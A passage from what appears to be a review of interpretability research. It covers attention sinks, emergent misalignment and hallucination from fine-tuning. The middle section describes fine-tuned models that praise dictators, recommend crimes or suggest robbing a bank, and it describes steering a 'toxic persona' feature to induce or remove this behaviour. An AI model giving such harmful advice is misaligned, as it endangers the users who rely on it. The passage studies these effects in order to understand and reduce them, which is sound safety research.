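Sandwich normalisation also normalises each block's output, so no block can add an extreme value to the residual stream. The QK variant normalises only the queries and keys at the input, instead of everything that enters the attention block. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others. These three designs reduced the spike by 86–98%, but sinks stayed about as common or became more common. With DynamicTanh, the model still used the first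 token as a fixed reference point, but in some other way.

The last row shows the opposite separation, with the spike growing tenfold while the sink ratio fell to 13.0% when the training loss left out the early positions in each text. Together with the DynamicTanh result, this shows a double dissociation between designs, in which massive activations are neither necessary for sinks nor enough to make them common.

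The remaining experiments suggest that sinks may be how a standard transformer switches off a head that isn't useful at the moment. When each head had a gate, a learned factor that can turn down the head's output depending on the model's current activations, both sinks and spikes largely disappeared. A gate with a fixed setting left the sink ratio at about 41%. Sun's team also argues that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by drawing attention away from distant ones, which would explain why sinks became rare when training ignored short contexts.

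Reducing the dimensions per head from 128 to 8 also lowered the sink ratio, to 4.1%, presumably because there was too little room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. But perplexity rose to 11.3, so this model was also worse overall.

Two ordinary training choices moved the spike and the sink ratio in opposite directions. Training on twice as many tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% but halved the spike. Training without weight decay lowered the sink ratio to 33.8% and more than tripled the spike, to 12,275.

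### One cause in a trained model, separable across designs

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of incidental features of the standard design. The ablation in LLaMA3 8B is compatible with this conclusion because it tests what a trained network relies on. LLaMA3 8B learned to build its sinks from massive activations, and it can't learn another way during the ablation. Retraining tests what a network needs in order to develop sinks at all, because the network can learn an alternative over billions of tokens.

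It is therefore reasonable to say that attention sinks and compressed middle layers have one cause in a trained LLaMA3 8B, but not in transformers in general. Researchers who claim a shared mechanism should say whether they mean one trained network, all networks of one design, or every network that shows both phenomena.

The theorem holds in every design, because it concerns only the lengths and directions of vectors. If one token's vector is much longer than all the others combined, the entropy must be low. Entropy can also be low without such a token, if all the tokens' vectors point in similar directions.

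The retraining experiments measured spikes and sinks but not entropy. Measuring entropy in the same models would test whether spikes also cause the compression valley. If they do, the model with a spike of 38,470 should have a deep valley despite having few sinks, provided that the spike makes its token as dominant as in standard models. The DynamicTanh model should have many sinks but no valley, unless something else compresses its tokens.

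Some evidence already suggests that the valley depends on the model's design. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares a standard model with one whose middle layers are narrower. The standard model's entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, but the narrower model's did not. The theorem implies that no single token can have dominated the narrower model's middle layers to the same degree.

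### Where massive activations arise

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's MLP block has unusually large learned scaling factors in the channels where the first token has large values, and the MLP block then amplifies the result. Before this layer, the first token's activation is about as large as any other token's. Afterwards, it points in almost the same direction for every prompt, and attention sinks begin in the next layer, as the account based on fixed keys predicts.

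Shi and colleagues found such a layer in models of several families and sizes. But some models, such as the two that build up their massive activations in stages, use more than one layer. MLP blocks aren't essential. When Sun's team replaced them all with extra attention layers, the spike was only 637, because it had to build up over several layers, but the sink ratio rose to 73.9%.

### Do sinks cause massive activations during training?

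The account so far runs from massive activations to sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that during training the influence runs the other way. Attention also determines where training signals go. If at is the attention that token t pays to the first token, and gt is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at t, then

gradient on the first token's value vector = Σ at × gt

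When thousands of later tokens attend to the first token, it receives gradients from all of them. In six models, the gradient reaching the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

Massive activations can relieve this pressure. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, the upper limit on its size is inversely proportional to the size of the token's activation, so an activation ten times as large cuts the limit to a tenth. Training may therefore favour massive activations at the sink.

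To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the gradients another way to shrink. They multiplied each value vector v by

|v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned constant. A sink's value vector is short. If its squared length is a tenth of C, this factor is about 0.09, and the gradient passing back through it shrinks to the same extent in all directions but one. For a vector whose squared length is ten times C, the factor is 0.91, so ordinary tokens are hardly affected.

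In a model with 300 million parameters, the excess gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Sinks remained, but massive activations became much smaller. The multiplication also changes the value vectors, so the team trained a control model in which it affected only the gradients. Massive activations shrank in that model too, which is good evidence that gradients contribute to them. The team ran the control only at this scale, and the experiments covered only Llama-like models with up to a billion parameters.

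The influence could run both ways. During training, sinks could create the gradient pressure that makes massive activations grow, and the trained network could then rely on those activations to produce its sinks. The gated models fit this account because they had few sinks and small activation spikes. The model trained without early positions is harder to explain, because its spike was ten times the usual size even though few of its heads had sinks.

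### What limits their growth

The need to reduce gradients explains why activations become large but not why they stop growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, attribute the limit to weight decay. They continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, with and without weight decay. The typical size of the first token's activations kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The largest activation levelled off with weight decay at a constant learning rate, but did not fall. When they varied the strength of the weight decay, peak height was roughly proportional to 1/√(weight decay), so four times the weight decay would roughly halve it. This agrees with the much larger spike that Sun's team found in their 7-billion-parameter model without weight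 decay.

The channels that carry the massive activations depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed had no channels in common among their top three. In the run followed most closely, the final top three already ranked highest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Like the 1-back heads in Trott's study, massive activations therefore develop reliably but in different places from run to run.

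The channels also compensate for one another. At training step 16,000, removing one of the top three from Pythia-410M reduced attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

### Why models fail to repeat a word

The sink mechanism also explains why some language models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually break off and produce unrelated text, which can include passages memorised from their training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the step in which a model recognises the first token.

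In the account above, a model detects the first token because that token can attend only to itself. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. At the first token, the average contains a single vector. After a long run of "poem poem poem", it contains mostly copies of one vector, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector whatever the weights. Suppose a prompt starts with 10 other tokens and a head attends equally to everything. After 10 repetitions of "poem", the opening tokens make up half of the average, but after 1,000 they make up about 1%. The first attention layer's output at the latest "poem" is then nearly the same as if "poem" were the first token of the text.

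In LLaMA-2 7B, two neurons in an early MLP block give the first token its massive activation. Yona and colleagues found that the same neurons also respond to repeated words, which then acquire massive activations and attract attention as sinks do. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the activations of both the first token and the repeated words, so normal sinks and those caused by repeated words share components. The number of repetitions needed to produce this effect ranged from about 450 in LLaMA-1 7B to 4,000 in Llama-3 8B.

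Removing these neurons would also destroy the normal sink. The team instead left the first token alone and, at every later position, fixed one of the neurons at its value for the second token, where it is normally inactive. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed little in three models. The largest change was a fall of 1.8 points, although Mistral 7B lost about 0.5 to 1.1 points on every benchmark. So one effect of a shared mechanism can be repaired without losing the other, if the two occur under different conditions that a repair can target separately.

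The evidence about false sinks is stronger than the evidence about the failure to keep repeating a word, because the team measured how removing the neurons affected the size of activations but only gave examples of the improvement in the model's text. Some words never produced false sinks in LLaMA-2, however often they were repeated. It also remains unclear how a false sink leads a model to reproduce its training data. Gated models, which have hardly any sinks, offer a further test. If false sinks cause the failure, these models should be able to keep repeating a word.

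## Do models misaligned by different training data share a mechanism?

Training one model with several designs shows whether sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Fine-tuning copies of one model on different data allows a similar test of harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

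According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical in both versions, so it can't explain the misbehaviour on its own.

Turner and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. In a typical example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance and then suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

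In most studies, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is reasonably coherent. Betley's team found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48, so rates from studies that use different questions are not directly comparable.

### The case for a common source

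Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that interventions based on one model's direction also suppressed misalignment in another. The suppression is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because a high cosine can come from an irrelevant property that the examples share.

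Wang and colleagues looked for a more interpretable source of misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and ranked the features by how much their activity rose in nine misaligned models. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in a group of fine-tuned models, including the one trained on insecure code. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

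Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad examples in the fine-tuning data, which lowers the training loss. Because the character isn't tied to one topic, the model's answers get worse on every topic. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in their experiments, although it only scores the model's answers and provides no text to imitate. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning draws on something the model has already learned.

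Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. A core common to all four domains captured 89–94% of each domain's subspace.

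Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing it during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have blocked everything the fine-tuning taught, not just its spread to other topics. Nadaf acknowledges that he can't tell whether he removed a misalignment structure or the model's capacity to represent a character at all. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

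In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how deleting it would change the loss on a set of bad answers. They then deleted the weights that most supported those answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice. It still learned to give such advice in the training domain, but gave fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Deleting weights chosen with one kind of advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind, whereas deleting randomly chosen weights did not. This is good evidence that the spread of misalignment beyond the training domain depends partly on the same weights in each case, although all three datasets again consisted of advice.

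Similar changes to the weights are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different harmful datasets change overlapping subspaces of a model's weights. But in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), the changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with those from fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and less with those from the model's original alignment training. This overlap may only reflect which subspaces fine-tuning tends to change, whatever the data.

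### The same heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the common source extends to individual attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Turner's medical, financial and sports advice. The copies started with the same weights, so a given head number refers to the same original head in all three.

They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response, and used the difference in average activations to find a misalignment direction for each model.
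2. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the activation in layer 23 towards the direction.
3. They ranked the 368 heads in earlier layers by this effect and kept the top five for each model.
4. They let each fine-tuned model write answers while its five heads produced the outputs that they would have had in the original model.

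Three heads were in the top five for all three models, two of them in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each model's five heads were chosen at random from the 368, the expected number in all three sets would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. This baseline is too low, since heads close to layer 23 can influence it more directly. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads, but random choices from those 96 would still share only about 0.01 heads on average.

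Restoring the original outputs of the five heads reduced misalignment in every model. For comparison, Haseeb and Tahir also restored the outputs of ten random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer.

| Fine-tuned on | No intervention | Selected heads restored | Random heads restored (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
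| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before. The effect was much weaker in the medical model, where misalignment was only 10.6 percentage points lower than with random heads (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Other heads or the MLP blocks, which the study did not search, must account for much of the misalignment there.

This experiment used each model's own five heads, so it doesn't isolate the three common ones. To study those, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their outputs from one misaligned model into another. They measured each model's preference S for a misaligned response over an aligned one, as the difference between the average log-probabilities per token. The recovery is

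recovery = (S with the donor's heads − S with the original heads) / (S with the model's own heads − S with the original heads)

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they have no more effect than the original model's heads. In the financial model, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical model's heads therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or about 0.58. The figure in the table differs slightly because it averages the ratio over prompts.

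| Donor | Into the medical model | Into the financial model | Into the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

The 95% interval excluded 1 only for the transplant from the medical to the financial model. By this measure the heads are largely interchangeable, which is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than their having the same positions.

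The evidence has several weaknesses. The final experiments used only nine prompts, and recovery on single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The medical model generated all the response pairs, so the three directions come from the same texts as well as the same starting weights. This overlap alone would make the directions similar, and it could favour the same heads in the ranking. The problem affects the transplants, although the test with freely written answers avoids it. Haseeb and Tahir also trained each model only once.

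A harmless fine-tune would provide a better baseline, because some heads may change under almost any training, just as some components appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a fourth copy on good medical advice. Restoring the original outputs of the medical model's five heads barely changed this copy's preference, from −0.151 to −0.147, which suggests that the heads don't have the same influence after every kind of training. But Haseeb and Tahir don't report which heads rank highest in the harmless model, or what happens when they transplant its heads into a misaligned one. If those heads also recovered most of the effect, the transplants would provide little evidence about misalignment.

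### Models trained on code

All three datasets in the head experiments pair users' questions with bad advice. Li and colleagues argue that this shared format explains much of the apparent convergence. They rewrote datasets in another format but kept the content. For example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request for a function that calculates eligibility. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which can also cause emergent misalignment.

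The table shows the cosines between misalignment directions, averaged over layers, in 32-billion-parameter Olmo and Qwen models.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
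| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Medical advice resembled opinions about music more than it resembled the same medical content written as code. A cosine of 0.8 between two sets of advice therefore can't by itself show that the models share a representation of *harm*. Format doesn't account for all of the similarity, though, because the medical advice and its code version still had a cosine of 0.46.

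Noise may have lowered some of these cosines. Training on the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the conversational versions, so there were fewer misaligned answers to average and the resulting directions are less certain. Comparing two directions extracted from separate halves of one code model's answers would show how high the cosine could be given this noise.

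An intervention in Olmo gave more direct evidence. The model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same tendency to misbehave, removing either should have lowered the rate. The code direction may instead carry something that limits misalignment in the medical model. The experiment covered one pair of datasets and one layer. Li and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing a random direction, which might itself change the rate in a model with so little misalignment.

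This result conflicts with the simplest reading of the persona features, which is that models misaligned by different data share a mechanism. Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in models trained on code as well as in models trained on advice. The studies used different models and different ways of finding directions. Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect across many fine-tuned models, a method designed to find what those models share. Li and colleagues extracted a separate direction from each model, so each direction mixes any shared part with everything else that distinguishes that model's misaligned answers.

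Wang and colleagues also found that each dataset activated its own combination of the ten features, and that the combination for insecure code was the most distinct. The code model's answers were more often about control and violations of privacy, whereas the advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. So even in GPT-4o, emergent misalignment seems to be several related behaviours that share some features.

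### Where misalignment spreads

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for why narrow training has broad effects. A fine-tuned model changes most on prompts that the original model represents in a similar way to the training prompts. They measured this with

distance = 1 − cos(activation on the prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

Both activations come from the model *before* fine-tuning, so the distance can predict misalignment in advance. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between distance and how "evil" the answers were averaged −0.73. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean the answers always became less evil as distance increased. The original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07), so it isn't just due to nearby prompts inviting worse answers from any model.

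The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the scores of individual prompts, because Li and colleagues sorted 822 prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also report the layer with the best result, though the trend appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, though not for insecure code, how open-ended a prompt is could explain some of the effect, because open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data.

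*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found a similar but weaker result with single questions. Activations before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions, especially where the original activations overlapped.

How well a model has learned a task may also affect how much misalignment spreads between domains. In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that it spread less on tasks that the original model did poorly. One possible reason is that a model uses the same computations for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing them in one domain changes them in all.

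Li and colleagues think that the effect of distance counts against a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced about the same trend as fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.65).

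Distance from the training prompts and a persona can also both help explain misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to activate a malicious persona when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Misalignment will then fall with distance, even though every misaligned answer comes from the same persona. An instruction to be evil activates the persona on all prompts, so distance hardly matters. The correlation between distance and misalignment therefore predicts where misalignment appears but doesn't identify its mechanism.

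### Doubts about robustness

A shared mechanism would matter little if emergent misalignment were an artefact. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further bad data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

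Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change of direction in the weights during fine-tuning, an internal sign of misalignment that Turner's team had described. They saw one such change, at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later rounds.

These findings weaken claims about how easily misalignment reverses and about one proposed internal sign of it, but they don't bear directly on whether misaligned models share heads or features. Nadaf points out that the unequal lengths were in the safe answers Rao's team generated, not in the data behind earlier results, and that their analysis of the weights involved no intervention.

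Emergent misalignment doesn't appear reliably across models, which is a more serious problem for any general claim. Nadaf cites a report by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that it largely fails to reproduce in open models. In his own experiments, training on insecure code produced only 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers. Training on insecure code framed as teaching material produced 4.5–8.0%, whereas Betley's team found less misalignment with that framing. His strongest results therefore come from models trained on advice, even though his subspace also covers code.

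### One mechanism, one per format, or a general rule?

Harmful datasets may all activate the same malicious persona. The toxic persona feature supports this, as do the shared heads and weights in the models trained on advice. But the results for insecure code in Olmo don't fit the literal version of this hypothesis, in which all misaligned models have one interchangeable direction.

Another possibility is that each data format has its own mechanism. This fits the high cosines between conversational datasets and the low ones between advice and code. It doesn't explain why the same medical content in two formats still had a cosine of 0.46, or why one persona feature affected models trained in both formats. If each format does have its own mechanism, two datasets in code format should give similar directions even if their content differs, but the published cosines don't test this.

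These cases may also have only a general rule in common. Fine-tuning would change a model most on prompts that resemble the training data, but the parts of the model responsible for the change would depend on the data. The effect of distance fits this well, but a single persona would produce much the same effect. If the rule is general, it should also hold for harmless habits, such as answering in rhyme. Li and colleagues measured only how evil the answers were, so their results don't test this.

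Models fine-tuned from the same original on different kinds of bad advice probably share part of a mechanism, including some attention heads and weights. The format and content of the data probably affect which other parts contribute and which prompts trigger them. It is still unclear whether models trained on code use the shared part.

### Crossing content with format

Researchers could decide between these readings by transplanting heads between models whose training data differ in content, format or both. Four harmful datasets would be enough: medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code, insecure code, and the same code rewritten as advice. Li and colleagues have already done part of this work by rewriting data in this way and releasing their models.

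The researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on each dataset, several times with different random seeds, and stop training when all the copies gave about the same proportion of misaligned answers. The responses should also have similar lengths across datasets. For each pair of models, they would transplant the top heads of both, in case the two models use different heads to send the same signal. They would then measure misalignment in freely written answers to a large set of new prompts, matched for their distance from both training sets.

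Two controls would give the results a scale. Transplants between copies trained on the same data with different seeds would show the highest recovery to expect. Transplants from copies trained on harmless versions of the data would show how much recovery has nothing to do with misalignment. The readings predict different results between these limits:

| Donor and target differ in | One mechanism | One mechanism per format | A general rule with separate mechanisms |
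|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | High recovery | High recovery | Low recovery |
| Format only | High recovery | Low recovery | Low recovery |
| Content and format | High recovery | Low recovery | Low recovery |

A partly shared mechanism would give intermediate recovery values. For instance, if recovery were 0.9 between models that differed only in content and 0.4 between models that differed only in format, the heads would carry a signal common to both formats and a larger one specific to each. Repairing the common signal would then reduce misalignment in every model, but much of the misalignment would remain.

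## Can one learning tendency produce both correct inferences and hallucinations?

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can enable it to draw correct conclusions that its training data never stated, but it can also make the model more prone to hallucination, or presenting falsehoods as facts. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes both effects to one learning tendency. The effects would then have a common cause in training, but not necessarily a shared set of components in the model. Like the finding that misalignment is strongest on prompts close to the training data, this is a claim about how the effects of training spread.

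### Associating two attributes

Suppose we fine-tune a model on three sentences:

- Alice lives in Paris.
- Alice speaks French.
- Raul lives in Paris.

The model may then complete "Raul speaks" with "French". If we replace the second sentence with "Alice codes in Java", the model may complete "Raul codes in" with "Java", although living in Paris has nothing to do with Java. According to Huang and colleagues, in both cases the model learns to associate two attributes and then applies the association to anyone who has the first, whether or not the first really implies the second.

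This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines pieces of knowledge from its training data that are not in the prompt. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that speaks German. They report that standard fine-tuning failed at first, but that once the training data included paraphrases of the descriptions, a model prompted as Pangolin answered in German.

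### What five language models inferred

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two attributes, such as being born in Brazil and coding in Assembly. The training data gave the first attribute for all 100 people, but the second for only four people in each group. They then tested whether the model could predict the second attribute for the other 16 in each group.

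They did this with one true association, between cities and the languages people speak there, and four accidental ones. One of the accidental ones matched the same cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris, for example, spoke Mandarin. The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, which are the five possible values of each of the two attributes. A score of 0 means the expected answer always came first.

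| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

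A useful baseline is a model that has learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language. It would score 2 on average if it ranked the five languages first, in the same order for everyone, because each language is the expected answer for a fifth of the people. Of the 20 results for accidental associations, 17 are below 2 and ten are below 1. The models therefore usually learned the accidental associations, but some results are hardly better than the baseline, and Qwen failed on two of the four.

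These scores probably overstate how readily ordinary fine-tuning produces such errors. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and association, and reported the result from the one that gave the best rank on the test people. The experiment shows that models can learn an accidental association from four examples per group, but not how often they would do so with a learning rate chosen for another purpose.

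The team also tested 500 real people from PopQA, a set of factual questions, after randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half of the people served as training examples for the sport. With 20 candidates, a model that had learned only to name a sport would score about 4.5. The five models scored between 0.68 and 3.30, so the effect isn't limited to invented names. The result for Llama is doubtful because its reported standard error (4.26) is larger than its mean (2.29), which is impossible for three runs with ranks of zero or more.

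### Does the comparison isolate one cause?

The true and accidental datasets have the same structure and were meant to differ only in whether the association is true, so a common learning rule is plausible. Every training example in Raul's group supports the conclusion about Java, and whether that conclusion is a hallucination depends on facts outside the data.

But a pretrained model has already learned the true association, that people in Paris usually speak French, so it might give the right answer for Raul after learning only where he lives. Huang and colleagues suggest that the true association was easier to learn because it agreed with what the model learned in pretraining. Correct inferences could therefore come mainly from pretraining, and hallucinations from the new examples. A control model trained only on where people live would show how much the examples of languages contribute.

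A true but unfamiliar association would give a fairer comparison. Researchers could invent a company whose Paris office requires Java, and another where the same pattern is a coincidence. If the model learned both associations from equally few examples, prior knowledge couldn't explain the correct inferences.

### Why two matrices generalise and one does not

To explain how the tendency could arise, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block. It receives a person and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and gives each possible answer a score:

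score of answer = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

W is a table of learned numbers that determines what the head outputs when it attends to each token. In a standard transformer, W is the product of a value matrix, which determines what the head takes from a token, and an output matrix, which turns this into a contribution to the residual stream. Theorists often merge the two and train W directly, since it can represent the same functions.

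The two versions nevertheless learned differently. One experiment used 80 people in 20 groups of four. The training data included the second attribute of only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the second attribute for the remaining 60 people.

The entry for "speaks" can favour languages over cities, but it is the same for everyone, so only Raul's own entries can favour French over German. The training data require Raul's entry for Paris to be high, but not his entry for French, so many tables fit the data equally well. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, tends towards particular ones. Researchers call this its implicit bias.

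Training a merged matrix tends to produce the table with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), while training separate matrices tends to produce one with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The nuclear norm is usually smaller when a few common patterns can account for the whole table.

A table reduced to two people and two answers shows the difference. Each number is the strength of an association relative to the alternatives, and x is the strength that training does not determine.

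| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0. The model then has no preference for French when asked about Raul. For a table of this size, the nuclear norm is

√(3 + x² + 2 × |x − 1|)

This equals about 2.24 when x = 0, but reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. At x = 1, the model associates Alice and Raul equally strongly with French. The separate matrices can represent both people with one feature for "Paris and French", which takes smaller weights than giving Raul his own feature.

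For larger groups, Huang and colleagues derived a minimum for the margin between the expected answer and any other, on a scale where the training examples have a margin of at least 1:

margin ≥ the smaller of 1 and √(people with both attributes in training / people with only the first)

With four people of the first kind and 16 of the second, as in the language-model experiments, the minimum is 0.5. With one of the first kind and 100 of the second, it is still 0.1, so in theory a single example is enough to create some preference for the associated answer. The formula does not depend on whether the association is true, so the minimum is the same for true and accidental associations.

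### From one layer to a large model

The theory simplifies the model by leaving out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights and, in its main result, by holding the attention pattern fixed. For separate matrices, the proof guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying the necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm, and that point may not be the minimum. Huang and colleagues proved that the merged version fails when attention can also change during training, but they left the version with separate matrices for future work.

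Extending the theory to large models is a bigger step, because they have many layers and MLP blocks and already contain a great deal of knowledge when fine-tuning begins. The experiments on the five language models show the behaviour that the theory predicts, but they did not measure nuclear norms or alter the proposed cause. Another learning rule might predict the same behaviour.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closer to testing the cause. The reversal curse is a language model's failure to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" after learning that Alice's husband is Bob. In their one-layer model, training on statements about husbands leaves all candidates for Bob's wife with equal scores, even with separate matrices. They proved that the model can overcome this if the training data also include statements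 that seem to add no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

The added statements make this a problem of associated attributes, because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob. The model learns that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it can apply this second attribute to Bob, just as it applied French to Raul.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples. Accuracy on the reversed questions was about 50% with the extra statements and zero without them. It was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The theory doesn't explain this difference. It also treats "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as equivalent, but the model learned to reverse the relation only with the second wording.

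Ma and colleagues also varied weight decay, which tends to reduce the nuclear norm when the matrices are separate. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, between 48% and 55% from 0.20 to 0.30, and 33% at 0.45. The initial rise fits the theory. The later fall may mean that strong weight decay also interferes with learning the facts. But this experiment measured only correct inferences, not accidental associations, so it doesn't show that weight decay affects the two together.

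The model also made a different error, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. It probably learned to copy the last name in the question, because that works for "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This shortcut developed much faster than the correct inference and then competed with it. So even in this small experiment, one training set produced correct and false answers through different mechanisms.

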